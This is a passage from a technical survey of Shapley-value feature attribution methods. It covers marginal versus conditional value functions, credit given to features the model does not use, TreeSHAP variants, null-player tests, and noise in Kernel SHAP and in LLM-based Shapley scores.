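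The defence's best argument is that Shapley values stay consistent when the comparison is reversed. If $x$ and $r$ change places, every Shapley value in the single-reference game keeps its size and changes its sign, so the reasons why one applicant scored higher than another are also the reasons why the other scored lower. A rule that gives zero to every feature inactive at the input being explained does not preserve this symmetry. In the worked example, it would require zeros for $X_3$ and $X_4$ when explaining the input, and for $X_1$ and $X_2$ when explaining the reference. A method that obeyed the rule and still gave matching answers in both directions would have to give all four features zero and assign the whole gap of 0.6 to the switch, even though the size of the gap depends on $x_1$, $x_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$.

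Comparisons also make sense where a function is flat, as $\max(0,X_1)$ is at $x_1=-0.5$. If someone asks why the output is 0 when the average is 0.25, the obvious answer is that $X_1$ is negative, and the Shapley value of −0.25 reflects this.

Raskutti and colleagues found this kind of flatness in a real network. They explained its classification of ten images of a handwritten zero, five where it was most confident of the correct digit and five where it was least confident. On the images it classified correctly, maps of the gradient were almost blank, because the final layer was saturated and small changes to a pixel barely moved the output. SHAP still assigned scores, though they were spread across the image. Ten images of one digit can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate a drawback of considering only small changes to the input, which is that the most confident predictions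 may be left unexplained.

### Credit for a word that the model did not use

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, give an example in which the credit looks much harder to defend. A made-up model scores film reviews between 0 and 1 by applying these rules in order:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
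3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7 from the second rule. The model never reaches the rule about "good". Here an absent word is simply a deleted one, so the reference is a text that contains neither word and scores 0. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{nice}}=\tfrac12(0.7-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.6)=0.4,\qquad \phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.7)=0.3.$$

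Deleting "good" from the full review does not change the score. The word still gets a Shapley value of 0.3 because, without "nice" in the review, "good" would be enough to give a score of 0.6.

In their other example, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the first rule returns 0.9. The scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and about 0.117 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very", even though the rule requires "very" and doesn't include "nice". This is because "nice" alone can raise the output to 0.7, while "very" has no effect without "good".

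Camburu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "explanation" and do not call these scores wrong. A feature-additive explanation gives each feature a signed weight, with the weights adding up to roughly the prediction. A feature-selecting explanation picks out a small set of features that would produce roughly the same prediction alone, such as "nice" for the first review and "very" with "good" for the second. They class SHAP and LIME as additive, and describe an additive weight as an average of the feature's contributions over a neighbourhood of the input, whereas a feature-selecting explanation concerns the input in isolation.

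They argue that the better choice depends on what the explanation is for, and that papers comparing the two kinds of method directly may be comparing answers to different questions. They also see a weakness in selection, since a model may have used all its features, leaving no small set to find. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) goes further and treats both kinds of explanation as ground truth, even for trivial models. It traces the difference to the original purpose of Shapley values, which was to divide a group's total gain fairly among its members. On this view, "good" gets credit as a backup because it could have produced most of the output if the other feature had been absent. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) renames the two kinds "neighbourhood" and "pointwise" explanations.

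This is a good reply to anyone who takes the minimal sufficient set as the only correct answer, but it is less helpful to a user who sees scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and assumes that the model used both words.

### What a score of zero establishes

If a Shapley value measures a contribution to a comparison, a score of zero means that the feature contributes nothing to that comparison. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method targets from the kind its zeros identify. A score identifies a kind of irrelevance if it is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in that sense. LOCO does this for risk-nullity. Shapley values generally don't identify the irrelevance they target, and which kind they target depends on the value function. Conditional expectations target statistical relevance, expectations under intervention target causal relevance, predictive loss targets usefulness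 for prediction, and replacement by a fixed baseline targets whether the function itself depends on the feature.

For interventions, the payoff is the expected output after setting the features in $S$ to the input's values. When the features are independent and none causes another, this payoff equals the marginal value function. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature gets a Shapley value of zero if intervening on it as well never changes the payoff, whichever group of the other features has been set.

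The words "for every group" are essential. The formula printed in their lemma covers only interventions on the feature alone, which is too weak. In the two-regime model, setting the switch to either position leaves the expected output at zero, so the switch satisfies the formula, yet its score at the worked input is −0.35. The proof relies on the stronger condition, which the lemma states in words. $X_5$ meets the stronger condition, but $X_3$ doesn't.

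The converse does not hold, because positive and negative contributions can cancel to give a value of zero, as they did in the model $X_1-4X_1X_2$. Raskutti and colleagues present this as a limit on what can be inferred from a zero. They know of no general condition in the literature on causal Shapley values that rules out cancellation, and of no evidence there that it is frequent.

With predictive loss as the payoff, the difficulty is reversed, because an irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and C influences the outcome, with some noise at each step. Once C is known, A adds nothing to the prediction, so removing A from the full model does not reduce the model's accuracy. But A improves predictions in groups that lack C, so it gets a non-zero Shapley value, much as $X_3$ does. If each group's loss is the lowest its features allow, an extra feature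 never makes the prediction worse, so contributions cannot cancel and a zero score does establish that the feature is irrelevant.

None of these value functions targets local inactivity, which Raskutti and colleagues treat as the target of gradient maps. They introduce their image experiment by naming local inactivity as the target for all five methods, including SHAP, but then explain the differing results by saying that gradient methods and SHAP have different targets. Only the second account fits their theory, and it supports the defence. $X_3$ isn't null in the sense that a Shapley value targets, so a non-zero score for it is not a mistake by that standard.

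### Whether the average comparison is worth having

A score can be correct for a comparison that nobody asked about. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that Shapley values can be read as contrasts but doubt that people want these particular contrasts. The usual contrast is between $f(x)$ and the average output, which the model may not produce for any case. For example, a model that returns only 0 or 1 may have an average output of 0.3, which nobody could have expected it to return.

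Replacing the average output with actual references, as Merrick and Taly do, removes this problem. But it still requires combining the scores from all the references, and each score is already an average over joining orders. Kumar and colleagues point to research showing that people are selective about contrasts. Their example is a species of beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. To explain why one beetle's wings differ from another's, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was.

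Kumar and colleagues don't work out the scores for the beetle. When a beetle with both mutations is compared with one that has neither and grew up at another temperature, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so Shapley values rank the causes in the preferred order. If the beetle has only one mutation, the mutation and the temperature get 1/2 each, so Shapley values no longer favour temperature. But both causes are then necessary, and it is less clear that people would favour temperature.

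Their point about action is stronger. Take the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $X$ has a standard normal distribution and the average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets 2, the highest possible output, and the feature's Shapley value is also 2. That person might see a large positive Shapley value for an $x$ that is already above average and try to raise it further, but any change would lower the output. Choosing a more desirable reference doesn't solve this. The Shapley value averages several contributions, and the effect of changing only that feature of the input to the reference's value is just one of them. For $X_3$ at the worked input, that effect is zero, whatever the reference.

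Even a Shapley comparison between just two cases uses the model's outputs on inputs that match neither case. Suppose a model returns $X$ when switch A is on and switch B is off, and returns 0 otherwise. The case being explained has both switches off and the reference has both on. Both outputs are 0, so there is no difference to explain, and changing $X$ alone would not affect the output in either case. Yet $X$ gets a score of $(x-r)/6$, where $x$ and $r$ are its values in the two cases, because it joins after B and before A in one of the six joining orders. A defender has to say that the inputs in between matter as well as the two cases. This position is coherent, but it is further from the everyday question "why this one rather than that one?" than the talk of contrasts suggests.

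Merrick and Taly don't trust the overall average either. They examined a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals for a certain hour. Over all references, the hour of day had an average score of only 3, while temperature had 47. But in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons, the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature. Its positive and negative scores had cancelled in the average. The 0.225 for $X_3$ is misleading in a similar way, because the average is 0 for one group of references and 0.45 for the other.

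They advise choosing the references to fit the question and looking at the spread of scores as well as the mean. In one of their examples, a model rejected a loan applicant with a high income, predicting a default risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, income and the ratio of debt to income both scored 0.00. When the applicant was compared with accepted applicants only, they scored 0.02 and 0.03. These scores are small, but the whole gap to be explained was only 0.23, and a rejected applicant is more likely to want the comparison with accepted applicants.

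References can also be a poor match for the case. For one person in an income dataset, Merrick and Taly drew the reference values uniformly from each feature's range. Capital gains then received almost all the credit (−0.79), because nearly every reference had a capital gain, while this person, like more than 90% of the people in the data, had none. References from the other regime in the two-regime model are not unusual in this way, because half of the population belongs to that regime.

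### How people read the scores

The comparative reading helps users only if they know about it. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, collected 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them from journals they consider leading. They judged that 42% of the papers treated the scores as information about marginal effects in the data, or how the real outcome changes with a feature. Another 15% were ambiguous. Typical claims were that a positive SHAP value means the variable promotes the outcome, or that managers should try to increase the features with the highest scores.

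A linear model shows what is wrong with this. In such a model, a feature's Shapley value is its slope times the difference between its value and its mean, so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. In simulations with 100 datasets, Ragodos and colleagues found that SHAP gave the correct sign of the effect less than half the time once there were more than about 20 features. The definition already implies a figure near one half for a feature with a symmetrical distribution, although they call the result alarming.

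As a remedy, they suggest dividing each score by the feature's distance from its mean, which recovers the slope in a linear model. In the two-regime model, this doesn't remove the credit to $X_3$. The result is 1/4 for every input with a negative switch, where the slope is 0, and 3/4 for every input with a positive switch, where the slope is 1. Neither value equals the average slope in the population, which is 1/2.

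The survey covers one field and depends on the reviewers' judgement of other people's wording. It also documents a different mistake from the one in dispute here. These papers drew conclusions about the world from explanations of a model, and they would have made that mistake even if every inactive feature had scored zero. The survey does show that many published authors don't treat a score as a comparison with a reference population.

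Kumar and colleagues cite more direct evidence of how people use the scores on models. In a 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists. Many participants misunderstood what SHAP shows and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Kumar and colleagues also mention a 2019 experiment in which Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

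### What "local" describes

Both sides can accept every number in the two-regime model, and both want zero for $X_5$. They disagree about $X_3$ because they apply the word "local" to different things. For Amoukou and Brunel it describes the input alone, so an explanation should depend on what the model does there, and credit from the other regime is an error. On the comparative reading, the input is local but the reference population it is compared with is not, so a zero for $X_3$ would leave out part of why the input's output differs from that of references in the other regime. Camburu and colleagues' "neighbourhood" is also broader than the word suggests, since it includes texts with most of their words removed.

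The comparative reading therefore justifies using the Shapley value to answer "why did this case come out differently from those?", but not presenting the same score, without mentioning the references, as an account of which features the model relied on for this case. Merrick and Taly want more than a mention of the references. They want the person who receives the explanation to choose them deliberately. If that person chooses only references from the input's own regime, $X_3$ scores zero in this model, and both sides agree on that score.

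## Features the model never reads: credit through correlation

Both sides of the dispute over $X_3$ agree that $X_5$ should score zero, since the two-regime model never uses it. With the marginal value function, exact Shapley values give an unused feature zero even when features are correlated. The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the values of the features in $S$, and under correlation it can give an unused feature a large score.

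### A model that copies one feature

Let the model be $f=X_1$. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard Gaussians (mean zero, variance one), with correlation $\rho$. The model never uses $X_2$, but anyone who knows $x_2$ can make a guess at $X_1$, and the best guess is $\rho x_2$. The conditional payoffs are therefore

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=\rho x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

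$X_2$ adds $\rho x_2$ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so

$$\phi_2=\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12(x_1-\rho x_2)=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

At the input $(1,1)$ with $\rho=0.9$, $X_1$ gets 0.55 and $X_2$ gets 0.45. The marginal value function gives them 1 and 0.

Giving $X_2$ credit is consistent with all of Shapley's axioms. Fixing $X_2$ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, so $X_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game, even though changing it never changes the model's output.

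The unused feature can even get a larger score than the used one. With $\rho=0.9$ and input $(0.5,\ 1.2)$, the output is 0.5, but $X_2$ gets a score of 0.54 and $X_1$ gets −0.04. At this correlation, $X_2$ has the larger absolute score at about 36% of inputs.

The scores also depend on which features are counted as players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant copy of a feature changes the conditional Shapley values of the others, although the model behaves the same on all real data. If $X_1$ is the only player here, it gets the whole output. If 99 exact copies of $X_1$ are added, each of the 100 features gets 1% of the output, because whichever is added first gets all the credit. Two auditors of the same model could report different scores because only one of them counted a sensitive feature that duplicates another.

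### The case for zero

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the axioms should apply to the model $f$, since that is what people want explained. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that does not change the output of $f$, whatever values the other features take. The null-player axiom applies to $v$ instead, and the conditional $v$ depends on both the data and the model.

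In their example, the model is $f=y^2$ and does not use a second feature, $x$. Nearly all the data have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The input to explain is the rare case $x=5$, $y=5$. Because $x=5$ occurs only with $y=5$, knowing either value is enough to predict the output of 25, so each feature gets half the credit for the 22.5 difference between that output and the average.

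Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values computed from the training data credited the other seven too. Some of this credit has little to do with correlation. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, fixing blood pressure leaves only one patient in the data. When every value is unique in this way, whichever feature is fixed first gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. They found that adding a tiny amount of noise had this effect on all ten features, including sex. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

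The same thing would happen in the two-regime model, even though its features are independent. If the worked input were a row in a large table of continuous data, conditional values computed from exact matches would give each of the six features, including $X_5$, about 0.05. This is an estimation error, and a better estimate of the conditional distribution would remove it. The 0.45 in the Gaussian example would remain, because it comes from the exact distribution.

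Sundararajan and Najmi say that the conditional version also breaks linearity. In their example, only $y$ is a player when the model is $y^2$, only $x$ is a player when the model is $x$, and both are players when the model is the sum. If both features are players in all three cases, the scores add up (11.25 + 2 = 13.25). The failure again comes from the choice of players, so the Dummy violation is the stronger objection.

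*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal argument. In its first example, $f=x_1$ and the two yes-or-no features are always equal. The unused $x_2$ gets credit of $x_1/2-1/4$, which is never zero. The paper then distinguishes the real features of a case from the numbers entered into the model. A person's height and weight have common causes, but anyone can type in a different height and leave the weight unchanged. To learn how an entry affects the output, one should therefore set it and let the other entries vary as they normally do, without conditioning on the value set. This is the marginal value function, and using it requires no knowledge of the causal relations among the real features, only that the inputs determine the output.

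Janzing and colleagues therefore think the SHAP software computed the correct quantity by accident, because Lundberg and Lee used the marginal version only as an approximation of the conditional one. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made one such improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They extended Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm for estimating SHAP values, to dependent features, and warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But whether an explanation is wrong depends on the definition used. In the Gaussian example, the marginal scores of 1 and 0 are badly off if conditional Shapley values are taken as the truth. Janzing and colleagues tested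 linear models against the opposite standard, a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, and found the conditional scores less accurate. That standard is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so each comparison takes one definition as correct from the start and can't show which is better.

A separate objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, because it combines values from different cases, as default LIME also does. With $\rho=0.9$, about a third of the combined pairs have one value more than three conditional standard deviations from its expected value given the other, compared with 0.3% of real pairs. This doesn't matter for $f=X_1$, but a neural network hasn't been trained on such inputs and may return almost anything. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a table with a column $X_3=X_1X_2$, where fixing $X_1$ and $X_2$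 while drawing $X_3$ separately produces rows that cannot exist.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use this to argue for the conditional version. They point out that two models can agree on every case that can occur and still get different marginal scores. Suppose $X_2$ always equals $X_1$. The models $X_1$, $X_2$ and $11X_1-10X_2$ then always give the same output. At $(1,1)$ their marginal scores are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(11,-10)$, while their conditional scores are all $(0.5,0.5)$. If only a model's behaviour on cases that can occur matters, the differences among the marginal scores are irrelevant.

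Frye and colleagues tested the marginal and conditional versions on an outlier-detection problem. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden yes-or-no value. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A tree-based detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five largest scores. The marginal version was wrong about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most, and the conditional version had a far lower error rate. The marginal version failed because it combines points with different hidden values, which creates artificial outliers.

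This is better evidence than the tests on linear models, because the right answer comes from how Frye and colleagues made the outliers, not from either Shapley formula. It shows that unrealistic inputs can distort the scores of features the detector relies on, but not that a feature the model never reads should get credit.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional score was similar for both networks. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias that the model still has through other features.

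Conditional scores have the opposite limitation. If one model reads sex and another reconstructs it from other features, and the two agree on all real cases, they get identical scores. An auditor therefore can't tell from these scores whether sex is an input to the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi raise a related worry, that an analyst could see credit for a prohibited feature and wrongly conclude that the model used it.

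### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality, without body mass index as an input, to health-survey data from 25,535 people. The marginal version gave body mass index a score of zero, but the conditional version credited it because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. This reduced the relative importance of the other features.

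"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports the marginal version with the example of a bank that refuses loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model doesn't read won't help. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed because the model is linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value on that scale. Still, the test fits an applicant who can change one feature without affecting the others.

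Their example for the conditional version is a biologist who wants to learn about cells and uses a model only to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A lasso model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it can easily keep the wrong one. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values did, because the conditional version shares credit with genes the model dropped.

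Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and found that marginal scores for that model worked about as well as the conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

Frye and colleagues explain why conditional scores suit the biologist. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, its conditional payoff for $S$ is the probability of the outcome given the features in $S$. The scores then describe how informative each feature is about the outcome, whether or not the model uses it. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gains in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten.

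Recent work has not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the marginal one aside. It uses models pre-trained on tabular data to address the main practical obstacle, which is that the conditional distributions are usually unknown. But a user's software may not compute the conditional version, and the original Kernel SHAP does not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal scores for sparse models and conditional ones for highly correlated data. The biologist has both a sparse model and highly correlated data, so that rule doesn't settle the choice, which depends on what the biologist wants to know. Raskutti and colleagues likewise hold that no definition of relevance is correct for every question, and that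 researchers shouldn't benchmark methods against each other unless the methods target the same definition.

Detecting bias doesn't require crediting an unread feature, either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes training a classifier to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If the classifier does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. In the Gaussian example, the marginal score of $X_1$ is $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_2$. A classifier could therefore detect the link to $X_2$ even though $X_2$ scores zero.

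*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that improbable inputs count for little. Its dummy axiom guarantees a feature zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on that feature. The guarantee doesn't cover $X_2$ in the Gaussian example, even when $\rho=0$, because the density still varies with $x_2$.

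### The two versions of TreeSHAP

For decision trees, the choice of value function is partly hidden in a software option. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, has two variants. The interventional variant computes marginal scores from a set of background cases. The path-dependent variant needs no background data. It follows the input's branch at a split on a feature in $S$, and at a split on a feature outside $S$ it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it.

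Many papers treat the path-dependent variant as conditional. *Explainable AI for Trees*, which introduced the software, describes its SHAP values as based on conditional expectations, and Kumar and colleagues classify the path-dependent variant the same way. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that it estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional game, even with very large datasets. They present two trees that compute the same function and have identical marginal scores, but for a substantial part of the data, the path-dependent variant ranks a different feature first in each tree.

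A small example shows how this happens. Let the model return 1 if two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. One tree splits on $X_1$ first, the other on $X_2$. At the input $(1,1)$ the scores are:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $X_1$ first | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $X_2$ first | 0.075 | 0.475 |
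| Marginal, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.275 | 0.275 |

In the first tree, if $X_1$ is absent and $X_2$ is fixed at 1, the algorithm still sends half of the weight down the branch where $X_1=0$, ignoring the correlation between the two features. If instead $X_2$ is absent and $X_1$ is fixed, the algorithm does account for the correlation, because the split on $X_2$ comes after the split on $X_1$ and its branch weights come only from cases that reached it. Frye and colleagues found the same bias toward early splits in their drug-use data, where the path-dependent scores roughly followed the marginal ones but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the variant assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

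The path-dependent variant gives zero to any feature that no tree splits on, whereas true conditional values can give it credit. But a tree can split on a feature that doesn't affect its output. Suppose a tree splits on $X_2$, then on $X_1$ in both branches, and returns $x_1$. Its output doesn't depend on $X_2$, but with the same data, the path-dependent variant gives $X_2$ a score of 0.2 at $(1,1)$, while the interventional variant gives it zero. Random forests can easily grow such trees because they consider only some features at each split.

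Filom and colleagues note that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A ranking that depends on the order of a tree's splits is a poor basis for choosing those reasons. The interventional variant avoids this problem, but it needs a large background dataset to be accurate and takes longer as that dataset grows.

### Why this is a separate problem

Amoukou and Brunel describe their objection as "orthogonal" to this dispute. Their criterion exempts features that depend on influential ones, so it permits both the conditional score of 0.45 and the marginal score of zero for $X_2$ in the Gaussian example.

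Choosing a value function can't resolve their own objection, because when the features are independent, $X_3$ gets a credit of 0.225 at the worked input under either choice. The table shows where each kind of credit can arise.

| Feature | Independent features, either value function | Correlated features, marginal | Correlated features, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never used | zero | zero | can get credit |
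| Locally inactive | can get credit | can get credit | can get credit |

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose that $X_5$ in the two-regime model is an exact copy of $X_3$, and the other features remain independent. With the conditional value function, $X_5$ changes the expected output by $x_3/2$ if it joins before both $X_3$ and the switch, which happens in a third of the orders. $X_3$ gets credit in the same way, so each scores 0.15 at the worked input, where $x_3=0.9$. The model never reads $X_5$, and $X_5$ is correlated only with a feature that has no effect at this input. On the local reading of the criterion, the exemption doesn't apply, and both scores should be zero. Switching to the marginal value function would reduce $X_5$'s score to zero but raise $X_3$'s back to 0.225.

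## What tests with features of known zero effect have found

Researchers can derive every score by hand for a model as small as the two-regime model, but for a trained network they usually have to run a test. They find or build a feature that they know has no effect on the prediction, run the attribution method, and check whether the feature gets credit. How to interpret the result depends on why the feature has no effect. Exact Shapley values with the marginal value function must be zero for a feature the model never uses, such as $X_5$, but need not be zero for a locally inactive one, such as $X_3$.

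### How a null-player test works

To identify the cause of any credit, a test needs four steps.

1. Build or find a feature with guaranteed zero effect, and establish whether the guarantee covers the whole input space or only this input.
2. Compute the attributions. Include an active feature as a control, since a method that gives every feature zero would otherwise pass.
3. Repeat with more samples. Random error halves when the number of samples quadruples, so credit that comes only from sampling shrinks towards zero.
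4. Compare the result with the exact value, calculated from the attribution's definition.

At the worked input of the two-regime model, these steps give the following scores, with a range of one standard error:

| Method and sample | $X_5$ (never used) | $X_3$ (locally inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all groups, 100 reference rows | exactly 0 | 0.225 ± 0.030 |
| Shapley values, all groups, 10,000 reference rows | exactly 0 | 0.225 ± 0.003 |
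| LIME, 5,000 artificial inputs | 0 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.02 |
| LIME, 500,000 artificial inputs | 0 ± 0.002 | 0.48 ± 0.002 |

A larger sample shrinks the credit that LIME gives $X_5$, but only makes the credit to $X_3$ more precise.

Comparing scores with the exact value also reveals when software computes something other than the stated definition. For example, the path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP gave a score of 0.2 to a feature that a tree split on but that did not affect the tree's output. More data would not have removed that score, and only comparing it with the exact marginal value of zero shows that the variant computes something else.

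The causes discussed so far affect the two types of feature differently:

| Cause of the credit | Never-used feature | Locally inactive feature | Does exact computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | can get credit | can get credit | yes |
| Correlation, with the conditional value function | can get credit | can get credit | no |
| Averaging over other regions | gets zero | can get credit | no |

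A test with never-used features can therefore reveal noise, correlation or faulty software, but not the averaging that Amoukou and Brunel object to. Their demonstration for LIME has this weakness. They set the model's coefficients to 0 for $X_1$ and $X_3$, 2 for $X_2$ and 5 for $X_4$, then plotted LIME's coefficients for $X_1$ and $X_3$ at inputs with a negative switch. Neither was consistently zero, and they conclude that LIME has the same problem as Shapley values. But if the model's coefficients are printed correctly, the model uses neither feature in either regime, so the plot shows sampling noise. Plotting $X_4$ instead would have tested the claim.

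### Noise from sampled groups

Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to the payoffs of groups of features. With many features there are too many groups to evaluate, so it samples them. Sampling can give credit to a feature the model never uses, even when every sampled payoff is exact.

Suppose a model returns $X_1X_2$ and never uses $X_3$. The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$, so a group of features has a payoff of 1 if it contains both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 0 otherwise. With three features, the six groups other than the empty and full ones have equal weight in the regression. Fitting it to all six gives the correct scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample misses the group $\{X_2,X_3\}$, the scores become 1/4, 5/8 and 1/8. These still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

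The error depends on the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the payoffs were a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the regression would fit them perfectly, and any sample large enough to determine the scores would give $X_3$ zero. Estimating Shapley values from randomly sampled joining orders avoids this error for never-used features, provided that the payoffs before and after a feature joins use the same reference rows. A never-used feature then adds exactly zero in every order.

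Randomly sampling reference rows also adds noise, even in software that evaluates every group. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, had to override a setting in the SHAP library that cuts larger background datasets to 100 random rows without warning. This sampling wouldn't affect $X_5$, which gets zero against any single reference, but the score of $X_3$ would vary by about 0.03 from run to run, as in the first row of the earlier table.

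### Noise from random outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine how this affects Shapley values. They treat parts of a prompt as features and score each group of parts by how closely the model's answer to that group resembles its answer to the full prompt.

The null-player axiom can still be proved, but only in a conditional form. A feature's score is zero if adding it never changes the observed payoff. With random outputs, that condition will rarely be met. The answers with and without a phrase are two separate draws, so they will usually differ even if the phrase has no influence on the model.

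Naudot and colleagues don't calculate how much credit such a phrase would get, but it follows from the Shapley weights. Suppose each payoff has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from one draw to the next, and all draws are independent. The score of a phrase without influence then has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$2\sigma^2\sum_S w(S)^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{p^2}\sum_{s=0}^{p-1}\binom{p-1}{s}^{-1}.$$

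The standard deviation of the score is $0.58\sigma$ with four features and $0.21\sigma$ with ten. Adding features reduces the noise in each score because each score then averages over more draws.

One remedy from Naudot and colleagues is a cache that stores the first answer for each group of features and reuses it. The payoffs then stay fixed during the calculation, so the Shapley axioms hold for them, including efficiency, which can fail if the software draws a new answer each time. But the cache does not correct the score of a phrase that has no influence. The formula for a single feature's score uses each group exactly once, so the calculation never reuses a stored answer. The score has the same variance as it would without the cache, and anyone who reuses the cache later gets the same wrong number. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching can make the model look less random than it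 is.

Repeated sampling does help. Averaging 100 answers for each group reduces the noise tenfold. With ten features, that takes 102,400 calls to the model.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms, then compared attribution methods that need less computation with uncached Shapley values, which they treated as the gold standard. Cached Shapley values agreed with the gold standard most consistently. But the experiment included no feature known to have zero effect, and the uncached values were themselves one random draw, so the result measures agreement between methods, not whether an irrelevant symptom would score zero.

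### A network that selects its own words

Before these studies, Camburu and colleagues looked for features with zero effect in a network trained on real text. Earlier tests mostly used very simple models or synthetic data, or relied on people to judge which words a model should use. A network can learn to rely on the wrong words, so a method that correctly reports those words could fail a test based on human judgement.

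Camburu and colleagues used three separately trained networks that predict appearance, aroma and palate ratings from beer reviews. In each network, a generator selects some of the words in a review. An encoder then predicts the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the selected words alone.

A word that the generator leaves out never reaches the encoder, but it can still affect the prediction by influencing which words the generator selects. In one example from Camburu and colleagues, a generator selects only "very" from "very good" and only "not" from "not good". "Good" matters in both cases, although the generator doesn't select it. To remove such cases, they fed the selected words back into the network by themselves and kept a review only if the generator selected all of them again. This removed 16% of the appearance reviews, 72% of the aroma reviews and 39% of the palate reviews.

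They also needed words that an explanation should rank highly. They called a selected word clearly relevant if removing it from the encoder's input changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1, and dropped every review without such a word. Together, the two filters left about 23%, 12% and 20% of the original reviews. These reviews usually had only one or two clearly relevant words.

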